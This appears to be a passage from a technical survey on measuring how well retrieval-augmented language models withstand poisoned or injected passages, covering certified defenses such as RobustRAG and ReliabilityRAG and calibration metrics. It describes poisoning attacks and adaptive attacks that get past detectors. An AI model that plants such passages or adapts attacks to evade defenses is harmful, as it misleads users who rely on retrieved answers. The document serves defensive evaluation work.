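RoBERTa loses less accuracy than BERT when the noise inserts a few words and more when it inserts many, so a test at any single level could mislead. The Robustness Index averages the results across levels, and RoBERTa does slightly better on it, with 0.246 against 0.263 for BERT (lower is better). But the average gives the mildest noise as much weight as the heaviest, and an attacker has no reason to choose the mildest. In RAG, the natural measure of attack strength is the number or share of poisoned passages, which the Poison Ratio Curve varies. An operator could then find the result that matches how much of the corpus an outsider could realistically poison.

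#### Which questions count

System A in the table answers more questions correctly under attack, while system B loses a smaller share of the answers it would otherwise get right. As with Korn's success rates, accuracy over all questions describes the whole system, while retention, which RAD measures, isolates the effect of the planted text. The starting condition can also vary. RAD starts from questions answered correctly with retrieved documents, while the Parametric Override Rate starts from what the model knows without them.

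RAD covers only questions the model handled correctly before the attack, but it still depends on the mix of those questions. Park and Lee separated questions whose answers appeared in the retrieved documents from those for which the right response was "unanswerable". With a GenADV passage added on NQ, Mistral's RAD was 89.3 on the answerable questions and 49.3 on the others, while Gemma's was 78.5 and 83.2. Mistral is therefore clearly more robust if the retriever usually finds the answer, and Gemma is if it usually doesn't. Gemma's advantage has a drawback, because it also wrongly replied "unanswerable" to 28.6% of the answerable questions. RAD leaves those out, since Gemma had already failed them before the attack.

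#### Average or worst case

AddSent tries up to five sentences on the model and keeps the most damaging, so it models an attacker who can query the system and revise, like the one in Shafran and colleagues' work. AddOneSent models an attacker who must plant a text without testing it. The worst case can also mean the most damaging type of attack, rather than the most damaging text for each question. In the health study, GPT-4.1 answered an average of 61% of neutral COVID-19 cases correctly across six types of misleading document, compared with 54% for an open model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. With Liar documents alone, the most damaging type for both models, DeepSeek's model scored 23% and GPT-4.1 scored 19%, although a gap that small could be chance.

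Average accuracy across attack types depends on which types the researchers include, so adding weak attacks raises the average without making any system safer. Weak attacks don't raise a system's accuracy under the worst attack tried, but that figure is only an upper limit on its accuracy under the worst possible attack, because an untested attack could lower it further. A lower limit that holds against all attacks requires a proof.

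## Proven lower bounds on accuracy under attack

An untested attack can do far more damage than the tested ones. Kumar and Sahaym (2026), in *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, built a detector that missed none of the poisoned medical documents in a basic test, but an attacker who knew about the defense got 97.7% of poisoned documents past it. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Protection Is Not One Event*, reviewed 118 papers on protecting RAG systems and found that most evaluations used attacks that don't adapt to the defense.

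For some questions, though, it is possible to prove that the answer stays correct whatever the attacker writes, as long as the attacker controls no more than a stated number of the retrieved passages. The share of questions with such a proof is the *certified accuracy*, and

$$\text{certified accuracy}\ \le\ \text{accuracy under the worst attack}\ \le\ \text{accuracy under the attacks tried}.$$

In *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024) present RobustRAG as the first RAG defense with a proven lower bound on accuracy under attack.

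### Answering from each passage separately

An ordinary RAG system puts all the retrieved passages into one prompt, so a single poisoned passage can influence everything the model writes. RobustRAG has the model answer from each passage separately and then combines the answers, so a poisoned passage can change only one of the answers being combined.

The simplest way to combine answers is a vote, which RobustRAG uses for multiple-choice questions. Suppose ten passages give 7 votes for "Canberra", 2 for "Sydney" and 1 abstention, and each corrupted passage moves a vote from Canberra to Sydney.

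| Corrupted passages | Canberra | Sydney | Abstained | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 2 | 1 | Canberra |
| 1 | 6 | 3 | 1 | Canberra |
| 2 | 5 | 4 | 1 | Canberra |
| 3 | 4 | 5 | 1 | Sydney |

The answer still wins if an attacker corrupts two passages, whatever text the attacker writes, because each passage has only one vote. Each corruption cuts the lead by at most two votes, so a lead of $L$ votes survives $c$ corruptions if $L>2c$.

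This calculation assumes the attacker can rewrite any passage. An attacker who can only add passages is weaker, because each addition pushes out only the lowest-ranked passage. Suppose the three lowest-ranked passages are the abstention and the two votes for Sydney. If the attacker adds three passages that vote for Sydney, they replace those three, and Canberra still wins by 7 to 3. A fourth replaces a Canberra vote and makes it 6 to 4. The ten votes are therefore safe against four added passages but only two rewritten ones. To certify an answer against $k'$ additions, the evaluator drops the $k'$ lowest-ranked passages and checks that the lead among the rest is greater than $k'$.

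For a whole test set, let $\mathcal{A}_i(k')$ contain every set of passages that an attacker could produce for question $i$ by adding $k'$ of them. If $r(P)$ is the system's answer from passages $P$, and $M$ is 1 when that answer matches the reference $a_i$ and 0 otherwise, then

$$\text{Certified accuracy}(k')=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ \min_{P\in\mathcal{A}_i(k')} M\big(r(P),a_i\big).$$

The winning answer also has to be correct. A 10-to-0 vote for the wrong answer, Sydney, scores zero even though it is very hard to overturn.

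Free-text answers need another method, since "Canberra" and "The capital is Canberra" should count as the same vote. RobustRAG's keyword version extracts the distinct keywords from each answer and counts how many answers contain each one. It keeps the keywords that appear in enough answers to reach a threshold, then asks the model to answer the question from those keywords alone. For short answers, the threshold is 3 or one-fifth of the number of passages that yielded an answer, whichever is lower.

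To certify a question, the evaluator sorts the words from the honest answers into those that will pass the threshold whatever the attacker does, those that can't pass it, and those that the attacker could push over it. The evaluator then runs the model on every combination of words the attacker could produce and records the worst result. If more than 15 words are in the last group, there are too many combinations to try, and the question counts as uncertified.

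A second version chooses each next token (a word or part of a word) by adding up the probabilities predicted from each passage and picking the token with the highest total. A corrupted passage can add at most 1 to any total, so $k'$ corrupted passages cannot overturn a lead greater than $k'$.

### How much RobustRAG can guarantee

Xiang and colleagues tested 100 questions from NQ and 100 from RealtimeQA, a set of questions about the news. They retrieved ten passages for each question through Google Search and certified the answers against one added passage. The table shows results for multiple-choice voting and the keyword version. The fourth column gives the lower of RobustRAG's accuracies under two real attacks, prompt injection and *PoisonedRAG*-style poisoning.

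| Questions and model | Clean accuracy, no defense | Clean accuracy, RobustRAG | Accuracy under attacks tried | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RealtimeQA, multiple choice, Llama 2 7B | 79.0% | 78.0% | not reported | 69.0% |
| RealtimeQA, multiple choice, GPT-3.5 | 80.4% | 76.4% | not reported | 69.6% |
| RealtimeQA, short answers, Llama 2 7B | 61.0% | 64.0% | 64.0% | 34.0% |
| RealtimeQA, short answers, GPT-3.5 | 65.4% | 56.4% | 51.6% | 37.8% |
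| NQ, short answers, Llama 2 7B | 57.0% | 56.0% | 55.0% | 31.0% |
| NQ, short answers, GPT-3.5 | 58.8% | 54.2% | 52.6% | 37.0% |

On short RealtimeQA answers, Llama 2's accuracy under the worst attack with one added passage is between 34% and 64%. The range may be this wide because the attacks were too weak to find real failures, or because the proof was too cautious to cover answers that are safe. The two limits alone don't show which cause matters more.

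The defense lowered GPT-3.5's clean accuracy on short RealtimeQA answers by 9 points but did not lower Llama 2's. In *ReliabilityRAG*, Shen, Imana and colleagues (2025) ran the keyword version on 500 NQ questions with three newer models, used GPT-4o to judge the answers, and found that clean accuracy was 6 to 10 points lower than without a defense for all three. Their retrieval set-up also differed, so the change of scoring method may not explain the more consistent drop. RobustRAG also takes 1.2 to 3.7 times as long per question with Mistral-7B.

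Certified accuracy on short answers is low partly because few retrieved passages contain the correct answer. Shen and colleagues found that, on average, only 26% of the passages they retrieved through Google for RealtimeQA contained it word for word, and 31% for NQ. With so few supporting passages, the correct answer often has too small a lead over other answers to be certified.

The keyword proof may also have a gap when few passages yield answers. If four honest passages and one malicious passage yield answers, the threshold is one-fifth of five, or 1, so a word that appears only in the malicious answer is also kept. The printed procedure does not cover this case because it considers only words that occur in the honest answers. Unless the software has an extra check, some of the certified scores for short answers could be too high.

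### Selecting documents that agree

ReliabilityRAG, the defense by Shen and colleagues, filters the documents instead of combining answers. It also starts by answering from each document separately. A smaller model then checks every pair of answers for contradictions, and ReliabilityRAG selects the largest set of documents whose answers don't contradict each other. If several sets tie, it picks the one with higher-ranked documents. Only the selected documents go into the final prompt.

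If the contradiction check never makes a mistake and the attacker controls fewer than half of the documents, the selected set contains exactly the honest documents. The honest documents all agree, so they form one set. A malicious document contradicts every honest one, so it can only join a smaller set of malicious documents.

A second theorem allows for mistakes. Let $m$ be the number of honest documents among $k$, let $\epsilon_1$ be the chance that the checker sees a contradiction between two honest answers, and let $\epsilon_2$ be the chance that it misses one between an honest and a malicious answer. The theorem requires that the attacker control at most one-fifth of the documents and that

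$$\epsilon_1<\frac{\mu}{m},\qquad \epsilon_2<\frac{(1-\mu)m-1}{(1+\delta)\,e\,m}$$

for some constants $0<\mu<\tfrac12$ and $0<\delta<1$, where $e\approx2.718$. The chance that a malicious document gets selected then shrinks exponentially as $k$ grows.

With ten documents, two of them malicious, and $\mu=\tfrac14$, the guarantee requires a checker that wrongly finds a contradiction in at most 3% of honest pairs and misses at most 23% of real contradictions. Even with such a checker, the guarantee is very weak, because one step of the proof bounds the chance of too many false contradictions by $e^{-\mu(m-1)/6}$, which is 75% here. Reducing that bound to below 5% would take about 90 documents, and the checker would then have to be wrong about fewer than 0.4% of honest pairs.

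Shen and colleagues therefore simulated small cases in which the checker reported a false contradiction 5% of the time and missed a real one 20% or 40% of the time. Malicious documents almost never got through until they made up about three of ten documents or seven of twenty. These results are encouraging but not a proof, and both the simulation and the theorem assume that the checker's mistakes are independent. An attacker would try to make the mistakes coincide. If a malicious document leads the model to a vague answer that the checker finds compatible with one honest answer of "Canberra", the checker will probably find it compatible with all of them.

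Honest documents also disagree more than the theorem allows, for example when some are out of date. Kumar and Sahaym ran their own version of the contradiction filter on four collections, and it removed 42% of the clean passages. But in Shen and colleagues' own tests on NQ, the filter lowered clean accuracy by less than 1 point for GPT-4o-mini and raised it for two smaller models.

For larger sets of documents, ReliabilityRAG repeatedly draws small samples, giving higher-ranked documents more weight, and compares their answers. The guarantee depends on the attacker's share of the total weight. With Shen and colleagues' settings for 50 documents, the top document has 10% of the weight, while the bottom twenty combined have less than 4%. If the contradiction check is perfect and the attacker controls only the top document, the method keeps malicious text out with a probability of at least 98%.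 If the attacker controls the top two, the guarantee falls to 62%. The proof is therefore most useful where an attacker would struggle to reach the top ranks, as in web search.

These guarantees all concern whether ReliabilityRAG keeps malicious documents out of the final prompt. They don't give a certified accuracy, because the model can still answer incorrectly from honest documents. RobustRAG's proof, by contrast, covers the final answer to each individual question.

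*PRA-RAG* (2026) gives a guarantee less directly tied to accuracy, an upper limit on the "semantic deviation" that poisoned passages cause when the method combines the retrieved text. A small deviation protects accuracy only if wrong answers are far in meaning from right ones, and "Sydney" and "Canberra" may be quite close. The paper's stated aim is to minimize the attack success rate while keeping accuracy above a chosen level, so that a defense can't succeed by refusing everything. *RAGSentinel* (2026) also presents its method as certifiable. It uses a "geometric consensus" and passes a trusted context to the language model. As with ReliabilityRAG, guaranteeing a clean context would not guarantee a correct answer.

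### What a certified score depends on

#### The number of corrupted passages

Each certified score holds only up to a stated number of corrupted passages, and RobustRAG does not enforce that limit. The main results allow for one corrupted passage in ten, which covers CorruptRAG and other attacks that plant a single passage per question. They do not cover the original PoisonedRAG experiment, in which nearly all the retrieved passages were poisoned. In the multiple-choice test, certified accuracy stayed above 50% with three corrupted passages in ten. In the short-answer test on RealtimeQA, it fell to zero with five, because accurate evidence can no longer outnumber false evidence at that point.

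Certified accuracy also depends on what the attacker can do to those passages. With Mistral-7B, the keyword version's certified accuracy on RealtimeQA was 38% against one added passage and 28% against one rewritten passage. For the version that adds up token probabilities, the corresponding figures on NQ were 29% and 13%. A certified score is hard to interpret unless it is reported with the number of passages attacked and the kind of access the attacker had.

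#### How correctness is scored

The proof guarantees a minimum score on $M$, so any fault in $M$ is also a fault in the guarantee. Xiang and colleagues count a short answer as correct if it contains the reference answer. If the reference answer is "Canberra", the proof guarantees only that this string will appear, and "It is Sydney, not Canberra" would count as correct.

A better scoring rule could replace this one without changing the rest of the method. For short biographies, Xiang and colleagues had GPT-3.5 rate the possible responses from 0 to 100 and took the lowest rating. In the few cases with more than 1,000 possible responses, they rated a random 100. The lowest rating in a sample can be higher than the true minimum, so those figures are estimates, not lower bounds.

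The proof also covers only the questions that were tested. Mistral's 38% comes from 100 questions, so sampling error alone could put the figure for similar questions between about 29% and 48%.

#### Systems without a certificate

Xiang and colleagues list a certified accuracy of zero for ordinary RAG because they cannot guarantee any correct answers under attack, but attacks on it can still fail. GPT-3.5 without a defense, for example, answered 51.6% of the short RealtimeQA questions correctly when one passage was poisoned. Similarly, *RAGPart & RAGMask* (2025) gives sufficient conditions for robustness at the retrieval stage, so a system that fails them may still be robust.

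Certified accuracy can't rank a certified defense against an uncertified one. In *GuardRAG*, Jiao, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested a filter that removes tight clusters of similar passages. Against this filter, the black-box PoisonedRAG attack succeeded on an average of 0.8% of NQ questions across six models, with five poisoned passages planted per question and ten passages retrieved. RobustRAG can't guarantee any answers at that level of corruption. But GuardRAG removes only clusters of at least three passages, so it would normally leave a lone poisoned passage in the prompt. RobustRAG's proof covers that case best.

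#### Questions that need several passages

Suppose one passage names the director of a film and another gives the director's birthplace. A model given only one of them can't determine where the film's director was born, so it abstains on both and there are no answers to count. ReliabilityRAG's software has the same problem because it discards documents that produce "I don't know" before it looks for contradictions.

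RobustRAG can put several passages in each prompt, but this leaves fewer votes. Ten passages in groups of three make four groups, so even a unanimous vote of 4 to 0 can become a tie if two corrupted passages are in different groups.

Xiang and colleagues tested only questions that a single passage can answer. They suggest splitting harder questions into simpler ones and applying RobustRAG to each. An error at any step can make the final answer wrong, so every step would need its own guarantee. If 38% of answers were certified at each of two steps, independently, about 14% of two-step questions would be certified at both steps.

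## How accuracy and confidence can be scored together

Certified accuracy, exact match and attack success rate all give "Sydney" and "Probably Sydney, but I can't be sure" the same score, although only the second reply warns the user that the answer may be wrong.

Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, study classifiers that can reject their own low-confidence predictions. They call a wrong prediction a "silent" failure if its confidence is high enough to pass the rejection threshold. To count silent failures in question answering, an evaluator needs the correctness $y_i$ (0 or 1) and confidence $c_i$ (between 0 and 1) of each answer $i$.

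Mistakes in $y_i$ carry over to every score below. If exact match marks the correct answer "Canberra is the capital of Australia" as wrong, a system that assigns it 95% confidence looks overconfident.

### Where the confidence comes from

*Factual Confidence of LLMs* (Mahaut et al., 2024) sorts methods for estimating a language model's confidence into five groups, which are the first five rows of this table. The last row covers labels such as Korn's "uncertain incorrect".

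| Source | How the evaluator obtains it | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | Averages the log probabilities of the words in the answer | Access to the probabilities |
| Probability of "Yes" | Asks the model whether the answer is true and reads off the probability of "Yes" | Access to the probabilities and an extra prompt |
| Stated percentage | Asks the model how confident it is | An extra prompt |
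| Agreement | Asks the same question repeatedly and compares the answers | Many runs and a way to match answers that differ in wording |
| Trained probe | Trains a small network to predict correctness from the model's internal activations | The model's weights and labeled examples |
| Wording of the answer | Has a person or an LLM judge label the hedges | Human labels to check the judge |

Token probabilities depend on how the model phrases a claim as well as on the claim itself. "Canberra" and "The capital is Canberra" can have different probabilities, although a person who is sure of one is equally sure of the other. Mahaut and colleagues tested eight Falcon and Mistral models, now old, and found that trained probes were the most reliable of the five confidence estimators they tested and that confidence often changed when they paraphrased the input. Evaluators comparing systems should therefore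 use the same question wording for all of them, or average over several wordings.

Agreement works with any system that answers repeated questions. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?*, draw $m=16$ answers $r_1,\dots,r_m$ to each question, take the most common one, $\bar r$, as the final answer, and compute

$$\mathrm{Agree}=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\mathbf{1}[r_j=\bar r].$$

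If 12 of the 16 answers are "Canberra", agreement is 0.75. But all 16 runs use the same retrieved passages, so a persuasive poisoned passage could make every run answer "Sydney", which would give an agreement of 1.0. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) makes the general point that consistent errors can go undetected by methods based on agreement.

These sources can also disagree with what the user reads. A model may write "Sydney" without a hedge even when its token probabilities are low, and the user sees those probabilities only if the software displays them. Training may widen this gap. *I-CALM* (2026) cites earlier findings that reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common last stage of training, can amplify overconfident language. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) reprints OpenAI's results for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, where the model's probabilities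 were well calibrated before reinforcement learning, and notes that later training can undo that calibration. An evaluator who wants to know whether users get a warning should measure the wording or percentage that users see. An operator who wants software to block doubtful answers could use any source in the table.

### Five scores for three systems

Suppose three systems each answer ten poisoned questions and get five right. System A assigns every answer a confidence of 0.9. System B assigns 0.8 to its right answers and 0.3 to its wrong ones. System C assigns every answer 0.5. Only B's confidence helps a user decide which answers to trust.

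| System | ECE | Brier score | AUROC | Area under risk-coverage curve | Wrong at confidence 0.7 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 50% |
| B | 0.25 | 0.065 | 1.0 | 0.18 | 0% |
| C | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0% |

Lower is better in every column except AUROC. C has the best expected calibration error (ECE), while B has the best Brier score and AUROC.

#### Expected calibration error

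ECE compares stated confidence with actual accuracy. The evaluator divides the range from 0 to 1 into $M$ bins and assigns each answer to a bin by its confidence. If bin $m$ holds $n_m$ of the $N$ answers, with accuracy $a_m$ and average confidence $\bar c_m$, then

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{n_m}{N}\,\big|a_m-\bar c_m\big|.$$

All of A's answers fall into one bin, where accuracy is 0.5 and confidence is 0.9, so its ECE is 0.40. B's right answers are in a bin with accuracy 1 and confidence 0.8, and its wrong answers are in a bin with accuracy 0 and confidence 0.3. Its ECE is therefore $0.5\times0.2+0.5\times0.3=0.25$. C is right half the time and its confidence is always 0.5, so its ECE is zero.

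C's perfect score is an example of a known weakness. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (2025) notes that a forecaster who always predicts the average outcome can get a lower calibration error than one who honestly reports what they know about each case. In *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models*, Chidambaram and Ge (2024) applied this trick to an image classifier by replacing its confidence on every image with a single constant, estimated from 10,000 separate images. Its predictions did not change, so its accuracy stayed at 85.14%. Its ECE fell from 9.42% to 0.18%, lower than with any of the established calibration methods they tried, but its Brier score worsened from 0.227 to 0.275. Several influential calibration papers, including early ones on question answering, report little besides accuracy and ECE, which are not enough to detect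 this trick.

C's score also depends on the attack rate. If A and C both get 90% of questions right on a clean corpus and keep the same constant confidences, A's ECE becomes zero and C's becomes 0.40. Pooling clean and poisoned questions can hide miscalibration. A system that always reports 0.7 confidence, and is right on 90% of clean questions and 50% of poisoned ones, has an ECE of zero on an equal mix of the two. Evaluations should therefore compute ECE separately for clean and poisoned questions.

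*Calibrate* (2022) and *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (2019) both warn that ECE also depends on the number of bins. With a single bin, B's average confidence is 0.55 and its accuracy is 0.5, so its ECE drops from 0.25 to 0.05. Using many bins can inflate ECE in small tests. Poisoning experiments often use 100 questions, which leaves about seven answers in each of 15 bins, so even a perfectly calibrated system could have an ECE of roughly 0.1 by chance.

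#### Brier score

The Brier score is the average squared difference between confidence and correctness:

$$\mathrm{Brier}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i-y_i)^2.$$

This version is for a single answer that is either right or wrong. Chidambaram and Ge calculated their figures with a version for classifiers, which sums the squared differences over every class.

The Brier score rewards honesty. If an answer has a probability $p$ of being right and the system states $c$, the expected score is $p(1-c)^2+(1-p)c^2$, which is lowest when $c=p$. The reason C does badly becomes clear when the score is split into two parts. If group $g$ contains the $n_g$ answers with confidence $c_g$, and $a_g$ is their accuracy, then

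$$\mathrm{Brier}=\sum_g\frac{n_g}{N}(a_g-c_g)^2+\sum_g\frac{n_g}{N}\,a_g(1-a_g).$$

The first sum measures miscalibration, and the second measures how evenly each group is split between right and wrong answers. A scores $0.16+0.25$, B scores $0.065+0$ and C scores $0+0.25$. C has no miscalibration, but its second sum is as large as possible.

*A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) lists as a drawback that the Brier score mixes calibration with accuracy. Suppose a fourth system gets nine of the ten questions right and always gives a confidence of 0.95. Its Brier score is 0.093, worse than B's 0.065, although it answers four more questions correctly. Most users would prefer the fourth system, unless one confident error would do serious harm.

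Zhou and colleagues used the Brier score to compare sources of confidence in RAG. They gave a Llama model English questions with different mixtures of relevant and irrelevant passages, none of them poisoned.

| Passages in the prompt | Stated percentage | Agreement over 16 answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.445 | 0.127 |
| Ten irrelevant | 0.139 | 0.192 |
| One relevant, nine irrelevant | 0.208 | 0.026 |

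The figures for stated percentages come from one of four prompts, and the other three gave quite different results. Agreement did much better when the prompt included a relevant passage, but slightly worse when every passage was irrelevant. A source of confidence may therefore work well with good evidence and less well without it, so its score on a clean corpus is a weak guide to its score under attack.

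#### AUROC

AUROC measures whether right answers have higher confidence than wrong ones. If $R$ is the set of right answers and $W$ the set of wrong ones,

$$\mathrm{AUROC}=\frac{1}{|R||W|}\sum_{i\in R}\sum_{j\in W}\Big(\mathbf{1}[c_i>c_j]+\tfrac12\mathbf{1}[c_i=c_j]\Big).$$

B's right answers all have higher confidence than its wrong ones, so its AUROC is 1.0. A and C give every answer the same confidence, so they score 0.5, the same as chance. AUROC uses only the order of the confidences, so it also works for log probabilities and other scores that are not on a scale from 0 to 1.

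AUROC ignores accuracy, so it can make a good defense look bad. Suppose an undefended system gets five questions right at confidence 0.8, four wrong at 0.3 and one wrong at 0.9, for an AUROC of 0.8. A defense then corrects the four low-confidence errors and raises their confidence to 0.8. Accuracy rises from 50% to 90%, but AUROC falls to zero because the one remaining error has the highest confidence. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation* (2019) warns that AUROC can mislead when the underlying models differ, and recommends the area under the risk-coverage curve instead.

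#### Risk and coverage

Suppose software shows an answer only if its confidence is at least $\tau$. *Coverage* is the share of questions for which it shows an answer, and *selective risk* is the share of those answers that are wrong:

$$\mathrm{Coverage}(\tau)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_i\mathbf{1}[c_i\ge\tau],\qquad \mathrm{Risk}(\tau)=\frac{\sum_i(1-y_i)\,\mathbf{1}[c_i\ge\tau]}{\sum_i\mathbf{1}[c_i\ge\tau]}.$$

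The risk-coverage curve plots risk against coverage as $\tau$ changes. B can answer half of the questions with no errors, and its risk then climbs to 50% at full coverage. A and C can't rank their answers, so an operator who shows only some of them has to choose at random, and the expected risk is 50% at any coverage. An operator might prefer to report coverage at a target risk, as *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026) does for a chemistry task. If the risk must stay below 5%, B reaches 50% coverage, while A and C can't answer any questions.

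*Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) gives the usual formula for the area under this curve (AURC). The formula sorts the answers from most to least confident, computes the risk among the top 1, the top 2 and so on, and averages these risks. B's AURC is 0.18.

AURC weights the most confident errors heavily. With ten answers and a single error, AURC is 0.293 if the error has the highest confidence and 0.010 if it has the lowest, a ratio of 29 to 1. These weights are a by-product of the formula and not an estimate of harm, though they may seem right for poisoning, where confident errors do the most harm. Traub and colleagues instead average the share of all answers that are both wrong and above the threshold over coverage levels, which reduces the ratio for the same single error to 10 to 1. In their tests, the change substantially altered the ranking of 13 confidence methods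 on five of six datasets.

#### High-confidence error

The quantity that Traub and colleagues average is also useful at a single threshold. They call it *generalized risk*, and for question answering it is the high-confidence error rate:

$$\mathrm{HCE}(\tau)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(1-y_i)\,\mathbf{1}[c_i\ge\tau].$$

The high-confidence error rate equals coverage multiplied by selective risk. If a system answers two of ten questions confidently and gets one of them wrong, its coverage is 20%, its selective risk is 50%, and its high-confidence error rate is 10%. Selective risk matters to a user who has just received a confident answer, while an operator can use the high-confidence error rate to see how often confident errors occur across all questions.

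The choice of threshold can decide the result. A's rate is 50% at a threshold of 0.90 and zero at 0.91. Two systems may also use the scale differently, so one system's 0.9 may mean no more than another's 0.7. Evaluators should fix the threshold before the test, and they need a better way to choose it than picking a round number.

### Earlier measures from image classification

Researchers who attack image classifiers have combined accuracy and confidence for years. Their attacks make tiny changes to an image's pixels until the classifier picks the wrong class. Guo, Bao and colleagues (2021), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation Framework for Deep Model Robustness*, include two such measures among their 23 metrics. If $m$ attacks succeed, $p_i(k)$ is the probability that the classifier gives to class $k$ on attacked image $i$, $\hat y_i$ is the wrong class that it picks and $y_i^{*}$ is the true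 class, then

$$\mathrm{ACAC}=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}p_i(\hat y_i),\qquad \mathrm{ACTC}=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}p_i(y_i^{*}).$$

The average confidence of the adversarial class (ACAC) and the average confidence of the true class (ACTC) together show how decisively an attack succeeded. A high ACAC with a low ACTC means the classifier strongly favored the wrong class. If both are around 0.45, the attack barely succeeded.

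*Adversarial hypervolume* covers a range of attack strengths. Guo, Gong and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Adversarial Frontier*, start from the margin between the probability of the true class and that of the strongest rival. For each size of pixel change $z$, they search for the attack that leaves the smallest margin, $F(z)$, with any negative margin set to zero. The hypervolume approximates the area under this curve up to a maximum size $\epsilon$:

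$$\mathrm{AH}\approx\int_0^{\epsilon}F(z)\,dz.$$

Hypervolume can distinguish models that accuracy can't. Two networks with the same architecture answered 76.28% and 76.34% of cases correctly under attack, but their hypervolumes were 0.725 and 0.589. Hypervolume can also reward overconfidence. When the team removed synthetic images from a network's training data, its accuracy under a different kind of attack fell from 54.70% to 40.84%, while its hypervolume rose from 0.462 to 0.563. The team suspects that the network had become overconfident, and recommends reporting both accuracy and hypervolume. The formula has a further problem for poisoning. It sets negative margins to zero, so a confident wrong answer gets the same score as a hesitant one, even though that difference matters most to a misled user.

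Only part of this carries over to free-form answers. An image classifier assigns a probability to every class on a fixed list, but a language model can word its answer in many ways or decline to answer. In a poisoning test, though, the evaluator knows both the reference answer and the target answer. If 9 of 16 repeated answers endorse Sydney (the target), 4 endorse Canberra (the true answer) and 3 abstain, confidence is 0.56 in the target and 0.25 in the true answer. The remaining 0.19 comes from abstentions, which have no equivalent in an ordinary classifier.

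Attack strength is harder to carry over from image classification to question answering. The size of a pixel change can grow smoothly from zero, but poisoned passages come in whole numbers, and one well-written passage may do more damage than five crude ones. An evaluator can plot confidence in the true answer against the number of poisoned passages, but the area under that curve will depend heavily on who wrote them.

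### Averages over different questions

ACAC and ACTC average only over successful attacks, and different attacks succeed on different systems. Suppose that ten questions are attacked and system X answers two of them incorrectly, each with a confidence of 0.90. System Y answers the same two incorrectly with a confidence of 0.95, and six more with a confidence of 0.50. Y does worse than X on all eight questions, but its ACAC is 0.61 and X's is 0.90, so Y looks much less confident in its errors.

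| Average confidence in the target answer | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks only (ACAC) | 0.90 | 0.61 |
| The two questions on which both systems failed | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| All ten questions, counting zero where the attack failed | 0.18 | 0.49 |

The second and third rows both give the right order. Comparing the systems only on the questions both failed isolates confidence, but it excludes any question that either system resisted and may leave very few. The average over all ten keeps every question but combines the success rate with confidence. Both measures are worth reporting, along with the success rate itself.

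The same problem may affect Guo, Bao and colleagues' warning that some networks trained to resist attacks still show high confidence in the adversarial class. Under one standard attack, an ordinary network got none of the images right, while a network trained to resist attacks got 35.1% right. The ordinary network's average confidence therefore includes many images that the other network's average leaves out, and those images are probably easier to defend.

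Leaving out refusals has a similar effect. Zhou and colleagues reasonably exclude refusals from their Brier scores, because a refusal has no answer to be confident about. But they also found that irrelevant passages made models refuse many questions they could otherwise have answered. The row for ten irrelevant passages therefore probably covers a smaller and different set of questions than the other rows. Evaluators could avoid this by also computing the score on the questions that the model answered under every condition.

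### Scores that reward saying nothing

A system that refuses every question never makes a confident error, so its high-confidence error rate is zero under any attack. The rate is also zero, at any reasonable threshold, for a system that always states a confidence of 0.1. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* describes a similar extreme, a program that never hallucinates but is of little use because it answers a fixed list of questions from a database and replies "I don't know" to all others.

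Plain accuracy has the opposite fault. If a right answer earns 1 point and both errors and refusals earn 0, a guess with any chance of being right has a better expected score than "I don't know". *Why Language Models Hallucinate* found this kind of grading in nine of the ten popular benchmarks it examined. It proposes telling the model a confidence threshold $t$, giving no points for "I don't know" and subtracting $t/(1-t)$ points for an error. If the model's answer has a probability $p$ of being right, its expected score is

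$$p-(1-p)\frac{t}{1-t},$$

which is positive only when $p>t$. A threshold of 0.5 means a penalty of 1, and a threshold of 0.9 means a penalty of 9. For 0.75, the paper gives a penalty of 2, but its formula gives 3.

With $t=0.75$ and a penalty of 3, system A answers all ten questions and scores $5-15=-10$. B answers only the five it gets right and scores 5. C abstains every time and scores 0, which is now better than A's score but worse than B's. The choice of $t$ still depends on a judgment about how much harm an error does, so it will differ between a trivia app and a medical one.

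*Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training* (Stutz, Hein and Schiele, 2019) prevents blanket rejection by choosing the confidence threshold on clean images alone, so that the classifier rejects at most 1% of the clean images it gets right. It then counts the errors that get past this threshold under attack. In RAG, an evaluator could set the threshold on questions answered from a clean corpus. A system that refuses everything would then fail, because it would also refuse questions it could have answered.

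This also removes the need to choose a round number. Suppose A, B and C state the same confidence for right answers on a clean corpus as they do under attack. Their thresholds are then 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, and their high-confidence error rates are 50%, zero and 50%. C no longer ties with B, because any threshold that keeps C's right answers also lets through its wrong ones. The 1% limit may be too strict for RAG, where a model can give many correct answers with low confidence. The threshold would then be so low that it blocked almost nothing, and a looser limit of 5% or 10% might be more informative.

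The attack must also be designed with the confidence threshold in mind. Stutz and colleagues searched for changes that made the classifier as confident as possible in a wrong class, since the threshold would reject a low-confidence error. On photographs of house numbers, the strongest single attack run against their defense produced an error rate of 23.6%. Taking the most damaging result for each image from 84 runs of seven attacks raised the rate to 39.1%. For a network with standard adversarial training, the rates were 52.1% and 56.0%, so relying on one run would have understated the error rate far more for their own defense. Most poisoned passages are written to change the answer, not to raise the system's confidence in it, so a low rate of high-confidence errors against them may be weak evidence of robustness to an attacker who aims for both.

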